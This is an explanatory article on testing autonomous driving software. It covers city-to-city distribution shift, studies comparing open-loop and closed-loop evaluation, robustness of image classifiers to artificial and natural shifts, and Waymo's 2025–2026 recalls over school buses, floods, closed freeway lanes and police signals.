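*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, criticizes Kalra and Paddock on different grounds, for ignoring everything about the car except its mileage. Real developers take many precautions and have grounds for confidence before the first mile, so the author would ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. The author also points out that even the most favourable calculation assumes that nothing changes, so that all past miles remain relevant. Moving to another city breaks that assumption, and a software update may too.

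### Moving to another city

Researchers can directly test how a change of location affects a model by training it in one place and testing it in another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* for detectors that find cars in lidar data. They trained one on KITTI, a dataset from in and around Karlsruhe, and tested it on Waymo recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The table gives average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for nearby cars in full view.

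| Detector | Seen from above | In 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the American data | 90.1 | 85.3 |
| Trained on the German data | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| The same, with the average size difference added to its boxes | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| The same, retrained on German cars resized to the American average | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| The same, retrained on ten labelled American scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |

The German detector could still find cars. In similar tests in the opposite direction, detectors from elsewhere found the German cars about as well as a local detector did, but drew boxes of the wrong size. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by more than 70 per cent of their combined volume. If a predicted box lies inside the true one but its length is 20 per cent too small and its width and height are each 10 per cent too small, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65 per cent, and the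 car counts as missed. If the boxes are compared only from above, height is ignored, so the overlap is 72 per cent and the same box passes.

Wang, Chen and colleagues note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while in Germany it was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. When they gave each detected car its true size, the 3D detection score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. They then tried two corrections that needed only average car sizes, which a developer could get from sales figures. Adding the difference in average size to the detector's output often overcorrected, because the detector already drew somewhat larger boxes for larger cars. Resizing the cars in the German training data, in both the lidar points and labels, worked much better.

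Geography did not account for all of the loss. The German recordings came from one lidar in clear daylight, while the American ones came from five lidars, sometimes in rain or darkness. The comparison therefore mixed a data change with an environment change. It was also an open-loop test, so it couldn't show whether the wrong boxes would have caused a crash.

Later studies have tested whole driving models in places other than where they were trained. Many use nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore that is also used in many corruption tests. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard nuScenes protocol trains and tests models on scenes from both cities, which hides any drop in performance from moving between them. In the CityGen benchmark, models are trained only on scenes from Singapore and tested on scenes from Boston.

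*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports an open-loop experiment in the other direction, with an end-to-end model trained only on data from Boston.

| Test location | Path error (m) | Planned paths that collide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 | 0.51 |

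The path error is nearly the same in Queenstown and One-North, but the collision rate is more than four times as high in One-North. A method that adapts the model while it runs recovered 10 to 36 per cent of the lost path accuracy.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate human drivers in Boston, then tested it in a closed-loop simulation of Singapore's roads, where traffic keeps left instead of right. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles and road edges directly rather than from camera images, so the experiment tested an environment change almost in isolation.

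The Boston policy reached its goal in 42 per cent of the nine-second scenarios. It left the road in 36 per cent and was in a collision in only about 4 per cent. In most of the other failures, it ran out of time. In the reverse test, a policy from Singapore kept to the left in Boston and met another car head-on after 3.6 seconds.

A policy trained on the same number of scenarios from Singapore succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, so the move to Singapore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the failure rate. Most of the other failures would have happened anyway, because 3,200 short scenarios are too few for good imitation.

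Wang, Rahmani and colleagues then let the Boston policy practise in a simulated Singapore, built from a map, speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. Copies of the policy drove all the vehicles. They earned rewards for reaching their goals and penalties for crashing, leaving the road or straying too far from the original human-like behaviour. Success rose to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on which version of the policy the researchers selected. The same practice on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore, so the improvement came from using Singapore's map and not just from the extra training.

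Those success rates probably overstate how well the policy drives, because in the main tests it controlled every moving vehicle and so met only drivers that behaved as it did. Real drivers in Singapore might leave smaller gaps or signal in unfamiliar ways, which a map doesn't show. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is still hard to capture, and don't claim that the policy is ready for the road.

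### Changes that nobody listed

All these methods start from conditions that somebody thought of. In the lane-closure example, the cones stand 5 to 15 metres apart. A crew might set them 25 metres apart, which is outside the range. The wind might blow two of them into the open lane, which needs a parameter that the testers left out. A police officer might stand in front of the cones and wave traffic through the closed lane, which calls for a different functional scenario. Pairwise coverage of the original list could be complete without including any of these cases. A simulator won't produce them by chance either, unless someone has programmed those possibilities into it.

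ISO accepts that in practice no definition of an operational design domain will cover everything that can happen where a car is used. Listing more conditions helps, but it can't show how many are still missing.

Driving on real roads exposes a system to events that testers didn't plan, which gives some indication of how often new kinds of event occur. Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 unusual events and sorts them by kind, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts the probability that the next unusual event will be of a new kind at about 40/2,000, or 2 per cent. This figure depends on how finely people sort the events, and it applies only to the roads where the fleet drove. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kind of event will be.

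Developers can also ask a separate team to write scenarios and keep them secret until the software is finished. If the car passes 99 per cent of the scenarios its developers knew about but only 80 per cent of the secret ones, the developers have fitted it too closely to the scenarios they knew. However, two teams of engineers in the same city may overlook the same things.

For the remaining situations, ISO asks for an objective boundary to the design domain and a fallback manoeuvre when the car leaves it. Testers can check the manoeuvre with situations they withheld from the developers, but it will work only if the car detects that something is wrong. They also have to vary where the car is when it performs the manoeuvre, because stopping short of the cones when a police officer is behaving strangely delays the passengers by a few minutes, while stopping on a level crossing could kill them.

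## Does passing one kind of test predict passing the other?

Very few studies directly examine whether driving software's performance on changed data, such as muddy or noisy recordings, predicts how the car will handle a changed environment, such as a closed lane. Most of the evidence comes from two other comparisons that are easy to confuse with this one. One is between open-loop and closed-loop results for the same driving software. The other is between artificial data changes, such as simulated fog, and natural ones, such as photographs from a new source.

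Comparing open-loop with closed-loop results compares test modes, so it gives only indirect evidence about the two kinds of change. Engineers can test a data change in a closed loop, for example by adding mud to a simulated camera's images while the car drives. They can also test some environment changes open-loop, as in the experiments that moved detectors and planners to new cities. The comparison still matters in practice because engineers mostly test data changes open-loop, while environment changes usually need a closed loop.

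### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline and online testing on three neural networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. All three came from a 2016 competition run by Udacity, an online school, and turn images from a front camera into a steering angle. The researchers ran them in 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Together, the scenarios covered every combination of values for any two of 32 attributes, including the weather, the shape of the road and the lane markings.

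In the open-loop test, each network received images from a drive by the simulator's automatic driver, and passed if its steering was wrong by less than 2.5 degrees on average. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car itself, and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the middle of its lane.

Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees to match the one-metre limit. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to react. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and if its direction is 2.5 degrees off, it ends up about 0.98 metres to one side (22.5 × sin 2.5°).

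| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed open-loop, failed closed-loop | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed open-loop, passed closed-loop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |
| Scenarios in which the tests disagreed | 45.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

Passing the open-loop test only weakly predicted passing the closed-loop test. Autumn passed 16 per cent of all closed-loop tests and 25 per cent of those in scenarios it had passed open-loop. The corresponding figures were 20 and 24 per cent for Chauffeur, and 16 and 20 per cent for Komanda. Failing was more informative, since 74 of the 76 open-loop failures were also closed-loop failures, although the networks failed 83 per cent of the closed-loop tests anyway. The two exceptions were close to the thresholds, and Ul Haq and colleagues think the car stayed in its lane only because the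 road was short.

In one scenario, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the middle of its lane because the small errors accumulated in the closed loop. By simple geometry, a car that heads 1 degree to one side is 1.5 metres off course after 86 metres, or about ten seconds at 30 km/h. A car that alternated between 1 degree left and 1 degree right would weave slightly but stay in its lane, even though its average absolute error would be the same.

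Engineers could still save time if they knew in advance which scenarios needed a closed-loop test. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for rules to predict this, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71 per cent accuracy. One rule predicted disagreement much better for Autumn, whose results differed 95 per cent of the time on curved roads. The rule did not hold for Chauffeur, which steered badly on curves in both tests, so its results there agreed slightly more often than not. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that engineers cannot use open-loop results to reduce closed-loop testing.

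These are old networks that only steer, and the experiment used one simulator. The counts also depend on the chosen thresholds, although Ul Haq and colleagues say that halving the permitted steering error would not change their conclusion. The weather and the road could both differ between scenarios, so the results cannot show whether a data change or an environment change caused a particular failure.

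### The seconds before a failure

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated an earlier version of this experiment, reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and did not confirm the disagreement. One of their two main objections to the original method was that an average over a whole drive can hide a few very bad seconds at the end. The other was that the steering angles treated as correct came from an automatic driver that had followed a different path from the network's, so they were not necessarily correct for the images the network received.

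Stocco and colleagues trained their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small physical car and its simulated copy round an 11-metre track. They made the cars fail by adding image corruptions of the kind in ImageNet-C during the drive. They measured the steering error only over the three seconds before the car left the track, using the steering angle from the most similar training image as the correct one.

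With this method, the open-loop and closed-loop verdicts agreed in 94 per cent of Autumn's simulated runs and all of Chauffeur's. Stocco and colleagues report that the verdicts agreed in 83 per cent of Autumn's runs on the physical car and 86 per cent of Chauffeur's, though the counts in their table give 81 per cent for Chauffeur. When they averaged the error over the whole simulated drive instead, the open-loop score missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. With the three-second window, it missed 2 of Autumn's failures and none of Chauffeur's.

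Averaging therefore explains much of the disagreement. But a tester can't know which three seconds to examine until the car has failed in a closed-loop test, and the failing car itself recorded the images in that window. The result therefore shows that a network's mistakes can be measured after a failure, not that a test on existing recordings would have predicted it. The window was also long, since at its top speed of 1.4 metres per second the car could cover more than a third of a lap in three seconds.

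On the physical car, the open-loop score also raised false alarms in 9 of 36 successful runs. In some of these, the network took a bend safely but differently from the human driver. All the failures came from corrupted images on an unchanged track, so the high agreement is evidence only about changes in data.

### Steering error and driving quality

Another way to compare the modes is to test many models and see whether those with the best open-loop scores also drive best. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) did this with 45 steering models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It measured each model's average squared steering error on recordings and the share of trips the model completed in a town and weather absent from its training data.

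Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in success (0.39 squared). Two of the models had the same error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 56 per cent of its trips and the other 4 per cent.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments when something had pushed the expert driver off course, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras that pointed 30 degrees left and right. A car gets views like these after it makes a mistake, and ordinary recordings lack them, which probably explains part of the gap between the modes.

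Changing the error measure also strengthened the correlation, to 0.61 with the absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than the squared error does, and to 0.65 with a measure based only on whether the model correctly steered left, right or straight on. But adding up errors over consecutive images brought no improvement, which Codevilla and colleagues found surprising, since a steady error in one direction should be worse than errors that cancel out. Compounding error may explain many failures without giving testers a simple score that predicts them. One model that crashed on every trip had made a single large mistake in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

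In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of TransFuser, an end-to-end driving model, on longer and busier routes in CARLA. They scored the driving on distance completed, with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Correlation with driving quality fell from 0.65 in the earlier study to 0.22 for the measure based on steering left, right or straight on, and from 0.64 to 0.56 for a measure that allows larger errors in sharper turns. So an open-loop score that tracks driving quality in one set of conditions may not do so in another.

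Aich and colleagues proposed a replacement that gives more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and seeing how much its answers varied. This raised the correlation to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they used several separate models to measure uncertainty instead. The comparison may overstate how good the new measure is, because the researchers optimized the weights of its components. On a small physical car in a pedestrian area, the plain error in steering and speed tracked the driving score better than the weighted version.

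All 82 models are variants of one design, and the researchers made some of them worse by switching off 10 to 30 per cent of the network while it drove. It is easier to tell a good model from a damaged one by its score than to tell two good models apart. A carmaker choosing between two strong candidates should therefore expect an open-loop score to be less useful than a correlation of 0.69 suggests.

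### Planners with perfect information

Camera-based models can fail because they misread an image. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The simulator gives every planner an accurate map and the exact positions of other road users.

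The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's path for the next eight seconds matches the human driver's. The closed-loop score combines safety, progress and comfort in 15-second simulations in which the planner drives. The other vehicles respond to the car in one version of these simulations and replay their recorded paths in the other. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop | Closed-loop, responsive traffic | Closed-loop, replayed traffic |
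|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 92 | 93 |

Among the six planners other than PDM-Hybrid, those that best matched the human path mostly drove worst. The correlation between their open-loop scores and their closed-loop scores with responsive traffic is about −0.92. Six planners are too few to establish a general law, but they show that the open-loop ranking can be badly wrong.

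IDM, which is more than twenty years old, follows the middle of a lane and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In one scenario it chose a different lane from the human driver's, which greatly lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly but drifted off the road as its small errors accumulated.

The connection between the scores can be weak. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid from PDM-Closed by using a learned model to adjust only the part of each planned path after the first two seconds. The simulator's controller never uses that part, because the planner supplies a new plan first. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, but the driving didn't change.

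*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, cautions that IDM may have an unfair advantage in these results because the responsive vehicles follow rules much like its own. That can't fully explain IDM's lead, because IDM also beat all four learned planners when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. PDM-Closed also has an advantage, because it chooses between possible paths with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's.

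### NAVSIM

The case for open-loop testing is stronger when the score measures the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from a human path. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind. The driving model receives real sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows that path while the other vehicles keep to their recorded ones. The score is

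$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

where $NC$ records whether the car avoided collisions that were its own fault and $DAC$ whether it stayed on the drivable area. $EP$ measures progress, $TTC$ time to collision and $C$ comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1.

A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 60 per cent of the possible progress scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83. A plan that takes the car over the kerb scores 0, however close it is to the human driver's path, and one that moves into a free lane is not penalised for differing from the human's choice.

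This brings open-loop results closer to closed-loop ones. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that NAVSIM's score matches closed-loop results better than distance measures do, and *BLUE* (2026), which presents an end-to-end driving model, also describes the score as the closer approximation. But when Aich and colleagues applied the score to their 82 models in CARLA, it tracked driving quality less well than it had on nuPlan. They suggest the score relies too heavily on assumptions about how other road users behave.

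The model makes only one decision in each NAVSIM test. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the score therefore measures a single proposed path, not how the model drives over a longer period among vehicles that react to it. If a plan leaves the car 30 centimetres too far to the left after four seconds, the test ends before a next plan could correct the error or add to it.

The second version of the benchmark deals with part of this problem. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), this version adds scenes in which the car has been shifted or rotated, so the model has to plan from situations outside its training data. The shifted views resemble those from the side cameras that Codevilla and colleagues used, and they test recovery from a mistake without requiring the model to make one.

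Learned models have also improved a great deal since the nuPlan comparison. *Driving on Registers* presents a camera-only model that scored 94.6 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM after training with extra simulated data. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did so well on nuPlan, scored 89.1. The finding that rules beat learning may therefore be out of date, but NAVSIM is a four-second test with replayed traffic, so it can't show whether learned models would also beat rule-based planners over a long drive.

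### Artificial and natural data changes

A separate question is whether a model that copes with artificial data changes, such as added noise, will also cope with natural differences between sets of images. The best evidence comes from image classification. Both kinds of change are data changes there, because the correct label for a photograph of a chair doesn't depend on who took it.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial changes. Others were natural, including ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

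Taori and colleagues used a measure that, like the relative corruption error, allows for a model's accuracy on the original photographs. It compares each model with the trend among ordinary models:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)$ are model $f$'s accuracy on the original and new photographs. The function $\beta$ uses the trend among ordinary models to predict accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the original ones. They called $\rho$ the *effective robustness*. Suppose ordinary models that classify 76 per cent of the original photographs correctly get 64 per cent of the new ones right. A model that scores 76 and 67 per cent then has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model that scores 80 and 68 per cent has none if the trend predicts 68 at 80.

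"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no effective robustness on the natural test sets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap in accuracy between the standard and natural test sets.

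Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disagreed in part. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they tested models on natural changes, including blurry photographs, artistic depictions of objects and pictures from other countries. Training with artificially altered images improved performance on some of these changes. One would expect this for blurry photographs, because real and simulated blur alter an image in similar ways. But no method helped with every change. Testers should therefore check whether an artificial change resembles the natural one they care about, rather than assume that robustness will carry over in general.

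Large pretrained models strengthened the case for varied training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, without ImageNet's labelled training photographs. The table compares the accuracy of one version of CLIP with that of ResNet-101, a conventional ImageNet model.

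| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2 | 60.2 |

When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's training photographs, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. A model can therefore improve on familiar data without improving on other data.

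*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training images and not to the captions. A sketch of a chair is unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the internet, which has many sketches. CLIP may have coped with these changes largely because the test images differed less from its training data than from ImageNet.

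### Accuracy on familiar data

The trend among ordinary models is good evidence that one test can predict another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar trends for many kinds of model and data, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on the shifted data too, and the relationship was often close enough to estimate one accuracy from the other.

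This is useful for choosing between models, but a high rank doesn't mean that a model meets a tolerance. ResNet-101's accuracy fell by almost 12 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, and by more than 43 from ImageNet to ObjectNet. Nobody could have calculated those losses from its ImageNet score alone. To draw the trend line for a new kind of change, testers need results from other models under that change, and they have to assume that the model they are testing will follow the line, which CLIP did not.

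The trend does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the relationship can reverse, so that choosing the model with the best score on familiar data means choosing a worse one for the new data.

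The driving results of Codevilla and colleagues are a reason to check whether this trend extends to closed-loop performance. Two of their models completed 92 per cent of trips in the town where they had trained. In a new town with new weather, one completed 56 per cent and the other 8 per cent. All these tests were closed-loop, so the test mode can't explain the difference. But the town and the weather changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the drop.

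### Changing the weather and the town separately

To learn whether coping with a data change predicts coping with an environment change, researchers would have to apply each change separately to the same systems, in the same test mode. None of the studies discussed so far does this, but an older one comes close. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator of that name and tested driving systems in new weather, in a new town, and in both at once. The table gives the percentage of trips completed among other vehicles and pedestrians, for a model that imitated an expert and a system with separate modules for perception, planning and control.

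| Test conditions | Imitation model (%) | Modular system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar town, familiar weather | 83 | 77 |
| Familiar town, new weather | 82 | 89 |
| New town, familiar weather | 38 | 24 |
| New town, new weather | 42 | 44 |

Weather in CARLA alters what the camera records but not how the tyres grip, so the new weather was a data change. Both systems handled it well. The new town had a different layout of roads and junctions, and both systems completed less than half as many trips there as in the familiar one. Anyone who tested them only in new weather would have greatly overestimated how well they would drive in a new town.

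The experiment has three weaknesses as a test of this question. The new town also had unfamiliar buildings and views, so moving there changed the data as well as the environment, and some of the loss may have come from perception. The new weather was also mild. In both towns, the modular system did better in the new weather than in familiar weather, which suggests that some of the training weather was harder. Thick fog might have reversed the result. Finally, a third system, trained by trial and error, completed only 7 per cent of its trips even in familiar conditions, so the comparison effectively rests on two systems from 2017.

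Results from two systems can show that doing well in new weather doesn't guarantee doing well in a new town, but two are too few to show whether the systems that handle one change best also tend to handle the other best. To find out, researchers would need to test dozens of current driving models at several severities of each change, for example with increasing amounts of mud on the lens and, separately, with decreasing grip on the road. If the models that performed best with mud also performed best on ice, an image test would at least help engineers choose between designs.

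Until someone does this, an engineer can use open-loop tests on altered recordings to find faults with little effort. The engineer should investigate any failure, although some will be false alarms. A pass is a good reason to run closed-loop tests of the same data change, but it is not evidence that the car will stop in time on ice or get past a closed lane. The engineer has to test those situations directly.

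## What have failures on the road shown?

Waymo issued five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 over how its cars handled school buses, floods, closed freeway lanes and police signals. The cars mostly had usable data but did the wrong thing in situations that called for unusual driving. Waymo did not blame a dirty or faulty sensor for any of the recalls. Poor camera images are the main issue in a separate federal investigation of Tesla.

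Waymo owns its fleet and updates the software remotely, so these recalls did not send cars to a workshop. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that American law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, even after fixing it. The manufacturer also writes the recall report, so the official record of what went wrong is largely Waymo's own account. In its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo left the space for the cause blank and gave its explanations in the descriptions of the defects and the lists of events.

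### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but drove on. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

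The car's perception system had detected the hazard, so the failure was in planning. The car slowed down, but it needed to stop. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars might do the same on other faster roads, but didn't explain why speed mattered. The planner may have given too much weight to the risk of causing a crash by stopping in a fast lane, but this is a guess.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars better at handling deep water. The restriction also works only where Waymo can anticipate a flood, so a car could still encounter deep water from a burst water main on a dry day.

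Waymo was still developing a final remedy for the 3,791 recalled vehicles when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove past them before the lights went off.

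In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path. Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians and other hazards worked fully throughout.

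On this account, the software had changed, but the environment (the buses and the law) and the data (the images) had not. A car that had passed a school-bus test in July could therefore fail the same test in September.

Waymo's explanation does not seem to cover every incident. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases from May 2025 onwards, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo told NHTSA that its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of these events, which suggests that some had happened before. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin's school district alone had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped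 school buses* (2025). Waymo had therefore not attributed at least eight of those to the fault it fixed.

Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November 2025, after validation it called successful. With the new software, the cars no longer prioritize clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The update was meant to improve the system without restricting where it drives. Austin's school district also asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect.

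On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether a recall's fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

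Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mainly between November 2025 and March 2026. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because police can issue a citation only after someone records the violation. The incidents after the fix do not prove that the original fault survived, since a different fault could produce the same behaviour. The query is partly meant to find what caused these incidents.

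### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026). By June 2026, Waymo had recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events involving Waymo cars. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman criticizes this as a repeated pattern of failed quick fixes.

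Waymo attributes the defect to software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first is a planning failure, in which a car might recognize the cones but drive between them to get away from a lorry, and fixing it means changing the car's priorities. The second is a perception failure, which requires better recognition of closures. Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognize the closure signs, but it does not say how many of the seven Bay Area cars failed in each way.

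The remedy addressed both explanations. From 16 June, new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and give them more remote help if they entered one. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, another car tried to overtake a police "traffic break" and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back. No cones block the lanes, so a driver has to infer from the patrol cars' movements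 that the road ahead is closed.

California's motor-vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and on 19 November filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so Waymo's only immediate response was to restrict where its cars could drive.

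Waymo says that the closed-lane events arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. TNW had already objected in June that construction zones are an everyday feature of American freeways. The lack of collisions is also limited evidence of safety, because eleven incidents without a collision are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a collision rate as high as 24 per cent in such incidents.

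### A police officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, covering the same number of vehicles, to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarizes the filing. On 8 May 2026, an officer at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. An NHTSA crash report (2026), probably of the same collision, places it in Austin, gives a speed of 8 mph and records no injuries.

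Two changes coincided in this case. The officer's signals replaced the normal rules of the junction, which is an environment change. The crossing traffic then removed the officer from the car's observations, although the right response was still to wait. Even a perfect camera in the same position could not have seen through the traffic. The software had to remember the officer's instruction, which was still part of the true state of the junction, and keep acting on it without any sign of it in the current images.

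Waymo updated the software between mid-September and 6 November, before it filed the recall. The update was meant to improve the system and did not restrict where the cars drive.

Waiting too long can also be a failure. A power cut can put out traffic lights across a district and change the right of way at every junction. During one in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to a filing with the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator. The cars drove on after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Not all the stops were at junctions, but the case shows why Waymo could not solve its problems with buses and police officers just by making its cars wait longer everywhere.

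### Failures of perception

An earlier Waymo recall shows that unusual situations can cause failures in perception as well as planning. Between 2022 and 2024, the company's cars sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, and had at least seven low-speed crashes. NBC Washington reports that Waymo updated all 1,212 affected vehicles by the end of 2024, several months before the formal recall.

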